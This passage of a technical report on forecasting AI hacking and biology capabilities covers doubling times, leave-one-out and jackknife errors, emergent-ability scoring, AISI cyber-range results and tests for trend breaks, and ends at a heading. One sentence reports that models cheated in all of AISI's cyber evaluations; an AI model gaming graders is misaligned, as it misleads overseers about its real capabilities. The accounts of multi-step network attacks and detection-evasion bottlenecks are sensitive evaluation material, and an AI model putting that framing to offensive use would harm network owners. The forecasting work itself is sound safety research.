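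The errors cancel less well when the models are far apart in skill. Weak models fail nearly all the long tasks, so those tasks mostly affect the newest models' horizons. If AISI's six long tasks are unusually easy for their length, the newest horizons are too high and the slope is too steep. Bootstrapping captures only some of this error. A random redraw of the 96 tasks usually contains between 2 and 11 long ones, but they all come from the same six.

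### Leaving out one model at a time

Leave-one-out refitting shows whether the slope depends on a single model. The range of slopes it produces is not a confidence interval, although it is easy to mistake for one.

Suppose six frontier models come out three months apart. Their horizons, measured in doublings above the first model's, are 0, 0.9, 1.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 3.4. The best-fitting line rises by 0.213 doublings a month, a doubling time of 4.7 months. Refitting the line with each model omitted in turn gives doubling times between 4.4 and 5.1 months, a range much like AISI's. The standard 95% interval for the line through all six models is 3.6 to 6.7 months, more than four times as wide.

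The leave-one-out range is narrow because any two of the refits share four of their five models. A method called the jackknife corrects for this overlap. If *b*ᵢ is the slope without model *i* and *b̄* is the average of these slopes, the standard error of the slope is

√( ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)² ).

The standard error here is 0.021 doublings a month. With six models and two fitted parameters, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors either way, so the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.7 to 6.5 months, which is close to the standard interval. Anyone with AISI's individual refits could do the same calculation, but the published minimum and maximum aren't enough.

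Bootstrapping over models is an alternative, but it is crude when there are so few, because a resample of six models contains only four different ones on average.

Neither method can account for a future model unlike the existing ones. If a seventh model arrives three months later with twice the horizon that the line predicts, the doubling time falls to 4.0 months, outside the leave-one-out range. AISI's trend failed in the same way in April 2026. The check was sound, but it tested only how much the slope depended on past models.

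### Choosing where the trend starts

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured hacking horizons separately, on 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models released since 2019, but every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The newest frontier models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

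Of the 15 models Clark lists, only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out before 2024. These three account for the entire difference, because a point's influence on a slope grows with its distance from the average date. GPT-2's horizon was about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Reaching Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours from there takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 9.8 months over the seven years between the two models. A line through just those two models would therefore have the same slope as the full fit.

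Going from a 3.2-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes another 3.6 doublings. Starting from February 2026, the horizon would reach 40 hours in late 2027 if it doubles every 5.7 months, or in early 2029 if it doubles every 9.8 months.

AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 probably also reflects a change of start date. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* derives the 8-month figure from horizons that rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure is for a period starting in late 2024. The earlier chart also relied on experts' estimates of task length, and AISI called its result an upper bound. The revision is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up between November and February.

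Fitting a trend only to recent models describes the current pace better but leaves fewer data points. METR had little confidence in its own fit to 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven models. If a forecaster starts the fit where the chart seems to bend, random scatter alone can make the recent trend look steep. It helps to choose the start for a reason that doesn't depend on the scores, as AISI does with the arrival of reasoning models. Formal tests can also check whether the bend is larger than chance would produce.

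### Why a high R² proves little

Forecasters often defend a trend with its R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line explains. In the six-model example, R² is 96%, but the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.7 months.

Almost any series that keeps rising will have a high R² against time, and a series of frontier models rises by construction, because each model must beat all the earlier ones. Even twelve numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, if sorted from lowest to highest and plotted at equal intervals, will typically fit a straight line with an R² above 0.9.

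A high R² doesn't rule out a change of pace either. The squares of the numbers 1 to 12 rise by 3 at the first step (from 1 to 4) and by 23 at the last (from 121 to 144). A straight line fitted to them still explains 95% of the variation, but it rises by only 13 per step. If these were log horizons, extending the line would predict little more than half the latest pace of progress.

An interval calculated from one curve leaves out the chance that another curve is right, so comparing different curves is more informative. Four curves match METR's task results equally well but give very different dates. For the exponential alone, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, and notes that even this range is too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

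### What all the refits have in common

Redrawing tasks or omitting models does not vary test conditions such as the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month rate.

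The larger budget also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A doubling time of five months at the lower budget would shrink to about three months at the higher one. AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a different period, so it should not be divided by 1.6. Lyptus saw a similar effect on a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from two million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder.

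The choice of suite can matter even more. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. AISI's figure for the same period and success rate was over an hour. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or almost 17 months at Peters's rate. Part of the gap may come from method, since Peters later listed single attempts among the study's limitations. Resampling within either suite would not have revealed the gap.

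Suites also change over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a suite of 96 tasks, 70 of which AISI uses for comparisons with older models. Eight of those 70 are at expert level, so each accounts for 12.5 points of the expert score. That month AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating that graders count as success inflates a model's horizon, and it also steepens the trend if newer models cheat more often.

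The last source of uncertainty is that the pace of progress may change. The April jump doesn't seem to be limited to AISI's tests. Epoch AI's hacking index put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, and Epoch found GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. As of 25 November, its blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time.

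In its original paper, METR randomly altered its data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, including tasks, runs, models and human timings, and recorded when horizons would reach one month of work. The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the 2024–2025 trend put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, before that interval begins. METR says most of its uncertainty comes from possible future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, neither of which the calculation includes.

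### From doubling times to dates

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and the threshold is 40 hours, about a work week. The horizon must double log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 times to reach the threshold.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, lowest leave-one-out result | 4.1 months | 22 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 25 |
| AISI, highest leave-one-out result | 5.0 months | 27 |
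| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 30 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 43 |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 52 |

The dates in the leave-one-out results span five months, and those in the whole table span 30. Even the full table understates the range, because it includes no doubling time faster than 4.1 months and AISI's two newest models were well above the 4.7-month trend. All six rows also assume a starting horizon of exactly one hour. If it could be half or twice that, each date could be one doubling time later or earlier, which is about five months at the 4.7-month rate and eight at the 8-month rate.

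AISI itself draws no such dates. It says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

### The long late tail

The wait until a threshold is the distance divided by the speed:

wait = log₂(threshold / current horizon) / *g*,

where *g* is the number of doublings per month. Dividing by an uncertain speed produces a lopsided range. In the six-model example, *g* is 0.213 with a 95% interval of 0.150 to 0.276, the same distance either way. The wait for 5.3 doublings is 25 months, with an interval of 19 to 35. The early end is six months before the central estimate and the late end is ten months after it.

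The range becomes more lopsided as the slope becomes less certain. If *g* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.376, the wait would run from 14 months to almost nine years. If the interval included zero, the late end would be infinite. A real possibility of a plateau has the same effect, however precise the slope is, because the crossing might never happen. The average wait is then infinite too, so a forecaster should report the median and other percentiles.

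A long late tail in the forecast does not make an early crossing unlikely. People preparing safeguards need to know the early end of the range, which depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks further acceleration is.

### Reporting the forecast

One simple way to include a change of pace is to give each scenario a probability. The weights below are only an illustration.

| Scenario | Probability | Months until 40 hours |
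|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up to one doubling every 3 months | 25% | 16 |
| The 4.7-month trend continues | 40% | 25 |
| Progress slows to one doubling every 8 months | 25% | 43 |
| Growth stops before 40 hours | 10% | Never |

The median is 25 months, the same as the single-trend forecast. But there is a 25% chance of a crossing within 16 months and a 35% chance that it takes at least 43 months or never happens. The leave-one-out range of 22 to 27 months covers only one scenario, which has a 40% probability. The weights are a matter of judgment, but so is extending a single trend, which gives the other scenarios a probability of zero.

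With these weights, a forecaster could write: "On AISI's hacking tasks, at 80% reliability and 2.5 million tokens per task, the median forecast for reaching a 40-hour horizon is 25 months from now. There is a 25% chance that models reach it within 16 months and a 10% chance that they never do. These figures do not account for errors in the human task times or differences between the tests and real attacks." The forecaster should also state which models and start date the fit used, and how to tell when a model has reached the 40-hour horizon. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its present suite could not confirm this.

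Predictions for the next few models make the forecast easier to check. Starting from a one-hour horizon, doubling times of 3, 4.7 and 8 months give horizons of 4.0, 2.4 and 1.7 hours after six months. If the measurement is uncertain by a factor of two either way, one model's result can't distinguish between the two slower scenarios. After 18 months the predicted horizons are 64, 14 and 5 hours, which are far enough apart to tell which scenario is closest, if the evaluator has built tasks long enough to measure them by then.

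## Whether dangerous skills appear gradually or abruptly

A trend line gives warning only if a skill improves gradually. If models showed no sign of a skill until one suddenly had it, the earlier scores would contain nothing to extrapolate. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped only at 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted these jumps.

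They also describe a case where researchers misread a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design but was trained with about eight times the compute, later scored well above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the key exactly, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

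Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right option a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 31%, 20% and 19%. Its top choice is wrong, so it scores 0 for accuracy. Its successor gives the right option 32% and the others 30%, 19% and 19%, so it scores 1. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the four probabilities, falls only from 0.66 to 0.62 (lower is better).

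Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored existing answers. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing metric. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. The researchers could also make small image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

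Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer improved at model sizes where the usual scores were still near chance. But they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation, and they couldn't predict from the loss at what size the usual scores would rise.

Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate training checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, even under the Brier score. Forecasters could watch for that level, but they can locate it only after some model has crossed it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still finds discontinuous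 changes in small models, using continuous measures of what happens inside the network. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that a jump in an all-or-nothing score may be predictable from a smoother measure. They don't object to all-or-nothing scores themselves, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out. Their claim about predictability is the one that matters for forecasting, and it is easiest to see in a task with many steps.

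### Thirty-two steps in a row

If a task has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each independently with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, then the chance of completing the task is

*p*^*n*.

The average number of steps completed before the first failure is *p*(1 − *p*^*n*) / (1 − *p*). For a 32-step task:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Full completion | At least one completion in ten runs |
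|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | Over 99% |

Between the second row and the last, the success rate on each step rises by nine percentage points, and the model goes from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it. An evaluator who recorded only completed tasks would probably see none at per-step success rates of 80% or 90%, and then a sudden jump.

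Partial credit shows the earlier progress. Suppose two models released six months apart complete an average of 4.0 and 8.7 steps. The formula gives success rates of 80% and 90% per step, so the failure rate has halved in six months. A 50% chance of completing all 32 steps requires a failure rate of 2.1% per step, which would take another 2.2 halvings, or 13 months at the same pace. The forecaster can estimate this date even if neither model has ever completed the task.

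Getting the same information from completions would be expensive. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete all 32 steps of AISI's exercise about once in 1,260 runs. AISI reports that one run of Claude Opus 4.6 on the exercise cost roughly $85, so each completion would cost about $107,000 on average.

The all-or-nothing score may still be the better measure of harm. An attacker who wants the data at the end of the chain gains little from a model that stops at step 15, unless a person can take over from there. Attackers can also retry, so a 19% success rate is nearly as useful as certainty in an unmonitored network, though in a defended one a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

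The same arithmetic applies to biology. In Anthropic's virus-recovery trial, the average protocol had 5.6 of 18 possible fatal errors with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If the errors were equally likely and independent, the chance of an error-free protocol would have risen from 0.1% to 0.7%. At Anthropic's cut-off of 1.8 errors, it would be 15%. A forecaster should extrapolate the average number of errors and then convert it into the chance of a working protocol, because the conversion causes most of the apparent suddenness.

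### AISI's simulated network attacks

AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. To steal data from a protected database, the model must move through about 20 machines in four sections of the network, stealing passwords and reverse-engineering software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one reached.

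AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finished. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model in the table had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
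| GPT-5.5 | Shown only on a chart | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Shown only on a chart | 6 of 10 |

From Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview, the average rose by just over a third, while completions rose from none to three. Measured by the average, the newer model is a solid improvement on one that already got halfway through the attack, but measured by completions, it has a new ability.

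When a model completes an average of 22 of 32 steps, its success rate on the steps it attempts is much higher than 69%, because a run that stalls early loses every later step. In the equal-steps formula, an average of 22 corresponds to a 97.6% success rate per step and a 46% completion rate, which is compatible with three completions in ten runs. A 69% success rate per step would give one completion in about 160,000 runs.

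For Opus 4.6, the formula gives 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%. The chance of no completions in ten runs would then be only 9%, which is weak evidence that some of the later steps are harder than the earlier ones. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the model can run out of tokens or retry a step.

Ten runs are too few to compare completion rates closely. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and solved nine of their 20 runs between them, there would be an 18% chance that the newer one solved six or more of those nine. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. No model had completed this range before, and the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The early checkpoint had become stuck in the range's ordinary computer network before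 it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

AISI described Mythos Preview's results on single hacking challenges as "continued improvement" and its results on the ranges as "significant improvement". One would expect this difference if small gains on individual skills multiply across a chain of steps.

### A harder range

AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while their predecessor,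 GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The multiplication of steps can explain part of this jump, but it still requires a large underlying improvement. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its true completion rate could have been as high as 22% (95% confidence). GPT-6 Astra's could have been as low as 76%. When the failure rate per step, *f*, is small, the completion rate is approximately e^(−*nf*), so the ratio of the two models' failure rates is at least

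ln 0.22 / ln 0.76 ≈ 5.5,

whatever the number of steps. A model that fails 5.5 times less often per step can complete chains 5.5 times as long with the same reliability. That is 2.5 doublings, or almost a year of progress at AISI's 4.7-month rate. It is a lot for one model generation, so either the pace increased or GPT-6 Astra got past one particular obstacle. The NCSC called the advance a major step change in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

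Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on separate skills. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. If an attack requires ten exploitation steps and each succeeds 85% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 20% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. So a modest rise in a single-skill score can make a full attack practical.

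Performance at avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. If attacking a defended network required one such step, an otherwise perfect attack would succeed only about half the time. A later model that learned to avoid detection reliably could then appear to make another sudden jump.

Single-skill scores can also fail to measure whether a model can combine the steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. On that suite, which counts only fully completed runs, Epoch AI lists 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Even an all-or-nothing score can rise in stages when the suite's scenarios vary in difficulty.

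### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a possible jump in one dangerous skill. Anthropic announced a leap in the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for each ability in June 2026. The model scored about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's hacking index, which mostly measures exploitation, so the result is evidence about the model's ability to write exploits.

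This jump remains under finer scoring. Much of it comes from ExploitBench and AISI's ranges, and Epoch AI uses partial credit for both. ExploitBench gives a model up to 16 points per vulnerability, depending on how much control it gains over the target. For the ranges, the index uses the average number of steps completed. Epoch AI couldn't include the Cooling Tower result because AISI had published the number of completions but not the average number of steps.

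Large gains also appeared on two suites without partial credit. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 known flaws, and SCONE-Bench covers 405 Ethereum contracts that real thieves had exploited. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was not visible on older suites because both models scored near the maximum. Some early comparisons also used the weaker Mythos checkpoint, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

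Epoch AI had no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partner companies up to $100 million in free usage, so they were also searching much harder. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, 3.6 times the effort would produce May's total with no improvement in the model.

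The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier models had found most of what Mythos Preview could find, although code that people have checked so thoroughly may have few flaws left.

A more controlled comparison points to a real gain. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer with access to the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often did as well or better for less money. The model's judgment was weaker, and it was only mediocre at deciding whether commands were safe.

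Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain and probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better severity assessments. Resolving that uncertainty would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget and counting the confirmed flaws.

A jump in exploitation skill alone would barely move a general index. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress is about eight points. If all 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's general index counted equally, an eight-point jump on its two hacking suites would raise the index by 0.3 points, or about a week of normal progress. Even for a model with scores on only 20 benchmarks, including both hacking suites, the jump would equal about three weeks of progress.

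A forecaster can notice such a jump by tracking the gap between a model's score in a domain and the score its general ability predicts. If the gap suddenly widens, that suggests a specialised advance, while a rise in every domain at once suggests a better or larger model overall.

### Four kinds of jump

A jump on a chart can have several causes, and each has different consequences for a forecast.

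| Kind of jump | What happened | Data that would reveal it | How to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | Steady progress crossed an all-or-nothing line | The same runs look smooth with partial credit | Extrapolate the partial score, then convert it |
| Bottleneck removed | A model solved the one step that had stopped its predecessors | Success on one step jumps while the others change little | Forecast the hardest step separately |
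| New training method | Developers found a better way to improve many skills | Models with and without the method differ at the same size | Refit the trend from the method's arrival |
| Gap between releases | Progress continued while no model came out | Intermediate checkpoints fill in the missing points | Plot by completion date, or wait for more releases |

Giving partial credit for completed steps does not make progress look gradual when one step is much harder than the rest. For example, in a 32-step attack, a model might have a 99.5% chance of completing each step except the twelfth, where its chance is 1%. It would complete 11 steps on average and the whole attack in 0.9% of runs. If the next model has a 90% chance on the twelfth step and is otherwise identical, the average rises to 28 steps and the completion rate to 77%. The first model's average does not predict this jump because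 its runs rarely reached the later steps.

An evaluator can test those steps by restarting the exercise just past the point where models stall. If the model then finishes easily, one improvement could be enough for it to complete the whole attack. AISI reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI says such a record can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Restarting at step 12 with a summary of the earlier work would help separate these explanations.

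The effects of new methods are harder to identify from outside because developers rarely publish models trained both with and without them. The method can also determine how large a model must be before an improvement appears. Wei and colleagues cite work in which training on written instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon achieved the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. If several developers' models start improving faster shortly after each developer adopts the same method, that is good evidence that the method is responsible.

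Gaps between releases can make steady progress look abrupt. If the failure rate per step starts at 5% and halves every six months, models released every three months would complete the 32-step attack 19%, 32%, 44%, 57% and 67% of the time. If the developer released only the first and last of these models, the chart would show a jump from 19% to 67%.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos fit the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to increase model size was itself effectively a break from the trend. Mythos Preview also improved between checkpoints. The newer version solved a range that the earlier one could not, and AISI notes that such jumps don't always require a new model.

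Mythos Preview's results probably combine several of these causes. Completion counts exaggerated the gain, but the partial scores were also above trend, which a scoring artefact can't explain. For GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, the most useful evidence would be GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate at each step. If Sol usually failed at the same step, GPT-6 Astra's result looks like the removal of a bottleneck. If Sol's failures were spread along the attack, GPT-6 Astra must have become more reliable at many steps, which would be stronger evidence of faster general progress in hacking.

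## Detecting a change in the trend

When a new model scores well above the trend line, a forecaster has to decide whether the line itself has moved. The model may be an outlier, in which case later models fall back to the old line. There may have been a level shift, where the line moves up once and then rises at its old slope. Or there may have been a slope change, where progress continues at a new rate. One formula covers all of these:

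*y* = *a* + *bt* + *cS* + *d*(*t* − *τ*)*S* + error,

where *τ* is the date of the break and *S* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. A level shift makes *c* different from zero and a slope change makes *d* different from zero. An outlier is a large error for one model, with *c* and *d* both zero.

These look identical on the day of release. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores six points above the trend line. The table shows how far above the old trend line later models should score.

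| What happened | At release | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Slope doubled about five months before release | 6 | 9.5 | 13 | 20 |

If scores scatter by a point or two, the next release will usually show whether the model before it was an outlier. Telling a level shift from a slope change takes about six months.

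### Why two segments always fit better

The usual test fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits two segments that meet at a break, and compares their squared errors. A straight line is a two-segment line with equal slopes, so the best two-segment fit can never have the larger error. In practice its error is almost always smaller, because it can bend just before the last model and pass exactly through that model's score.

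One correction is to charge for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = *n* ln(*RSS* / *n*) + *k* ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of models, *RSS* is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. The fit with the lower BIC wins. Two segments need two more parameters than a line, a second slope and a break date. With 12 models, they win only if they cut the squared error by more than 34%. With 40 models, a cut of 17% is enough.

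Even this penalty can be too lenient, because a forecaster who tries every possible break date may find one that fits well by chance. A safer check is to simulate a thousand series with no break but the same number of models and the same scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement as large as the one in the real data.

The other correction is to hold out data. The forecaster fits both curves to the early models and compares how well they predict the later ones. A curve that bends to follow noise will predict badly. This method needs several releases after the break, so it can confirm a change only months after it happened.

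### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test of this kind is Epoch AI's April 2026 study. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built with item response theory from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath
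- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

To each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two segments if BIC prefers them |
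| Line with a logarithmic term | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff (June 2024 for the ECI), predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation to the training data and repeated the process. It measured errors at several lead times and chose six months as the main one. To test how robust each ranking was, it dropped one data point at a time and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

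The reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump (a level shift) and then improved two to three times as fast as other models (a slope change). On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent training at such a restricted setup. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

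These conclusions held across four ways of choosing the data points. One of them interpolates daily scores between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

In Epoch AI's study, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the split, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it is still speeding up. Epoch AI also chose the split knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered, which gives it an advantage that testing on held-out data cannot remove. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have included it among the candidates.

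Epoch AI repeated the ECI fit with data from 1 September 2026. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

### Does the speedup extend to biology and hacking?

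Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both fields, which are easy to train on with reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The acceleration may be weaker where answers are harder to check.

Hacking resembles programming in this respect, since a model either produces the flag or does not. We would therefore expect progress in hacking to have sped up too, and the evidence supports this. In Lyptus Research's data, time horizons double faster when the fit starts in 2024, and in April 2026 two models exceeded even AISI's revised trend.

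It is less clear that progress in biology has sped up. A program cannot easily check advice on a failed experiment, and all the published Virology Capabilities Test scores used in this report come from reasoning models, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. A doubling in the ECI's pace therefore doesn't justify doubling the pace of a biology trend. But progress could speed up separately on biological tasks that a program can score, such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein.

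METR's tests of recent Claude models show the same division. In findings that Anthropic published in its September 2026 system card, METR reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a budget-limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The model was still below expert level on an open-ended research task and on judging conceptual arguments. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

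### A detector with many false alarms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study behind the ECI's method, tested how quickly a new acceleration could be detected. The researchers simulated models that suddenly start improving two, four or eight times as fast while benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores from the simulation, estimated each model's capability from those scores alone, and fitted two line segments to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was at least about twice the earlier one.

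With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

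The method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If the pace doubles in 10 out of 100 periods and the method catches every doubling, it will raise 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones in the other 90 periods, so only about 23% of its alarms will be real. The researchers recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

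A slope fitted to only two or three new models is very noisy and will often exceed twice the old slope by chance, whether or not the trend has changed. This noise probably explains both the early detections and the false alarms.

On real data, the fitted break is in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. Missing the threshold is not evidence against a doubling, because even with plentiful data, about half of the estimates of a true ratio of 2 would fall below 2. METR's time horizons show a similar speedup of 1.75 times, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

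The April break is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because the first of them came out five months later. The early date could be a side effect of the method. Segments that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so they bend early to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's two lines from September 2026 illustrate this. They are 4.7 points apart when the first reasoning models appear, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, they meet 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A two-segment fit could therefore date the break to the spring even if the trend didn't change until September 2024.

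### Anthropic's slope check

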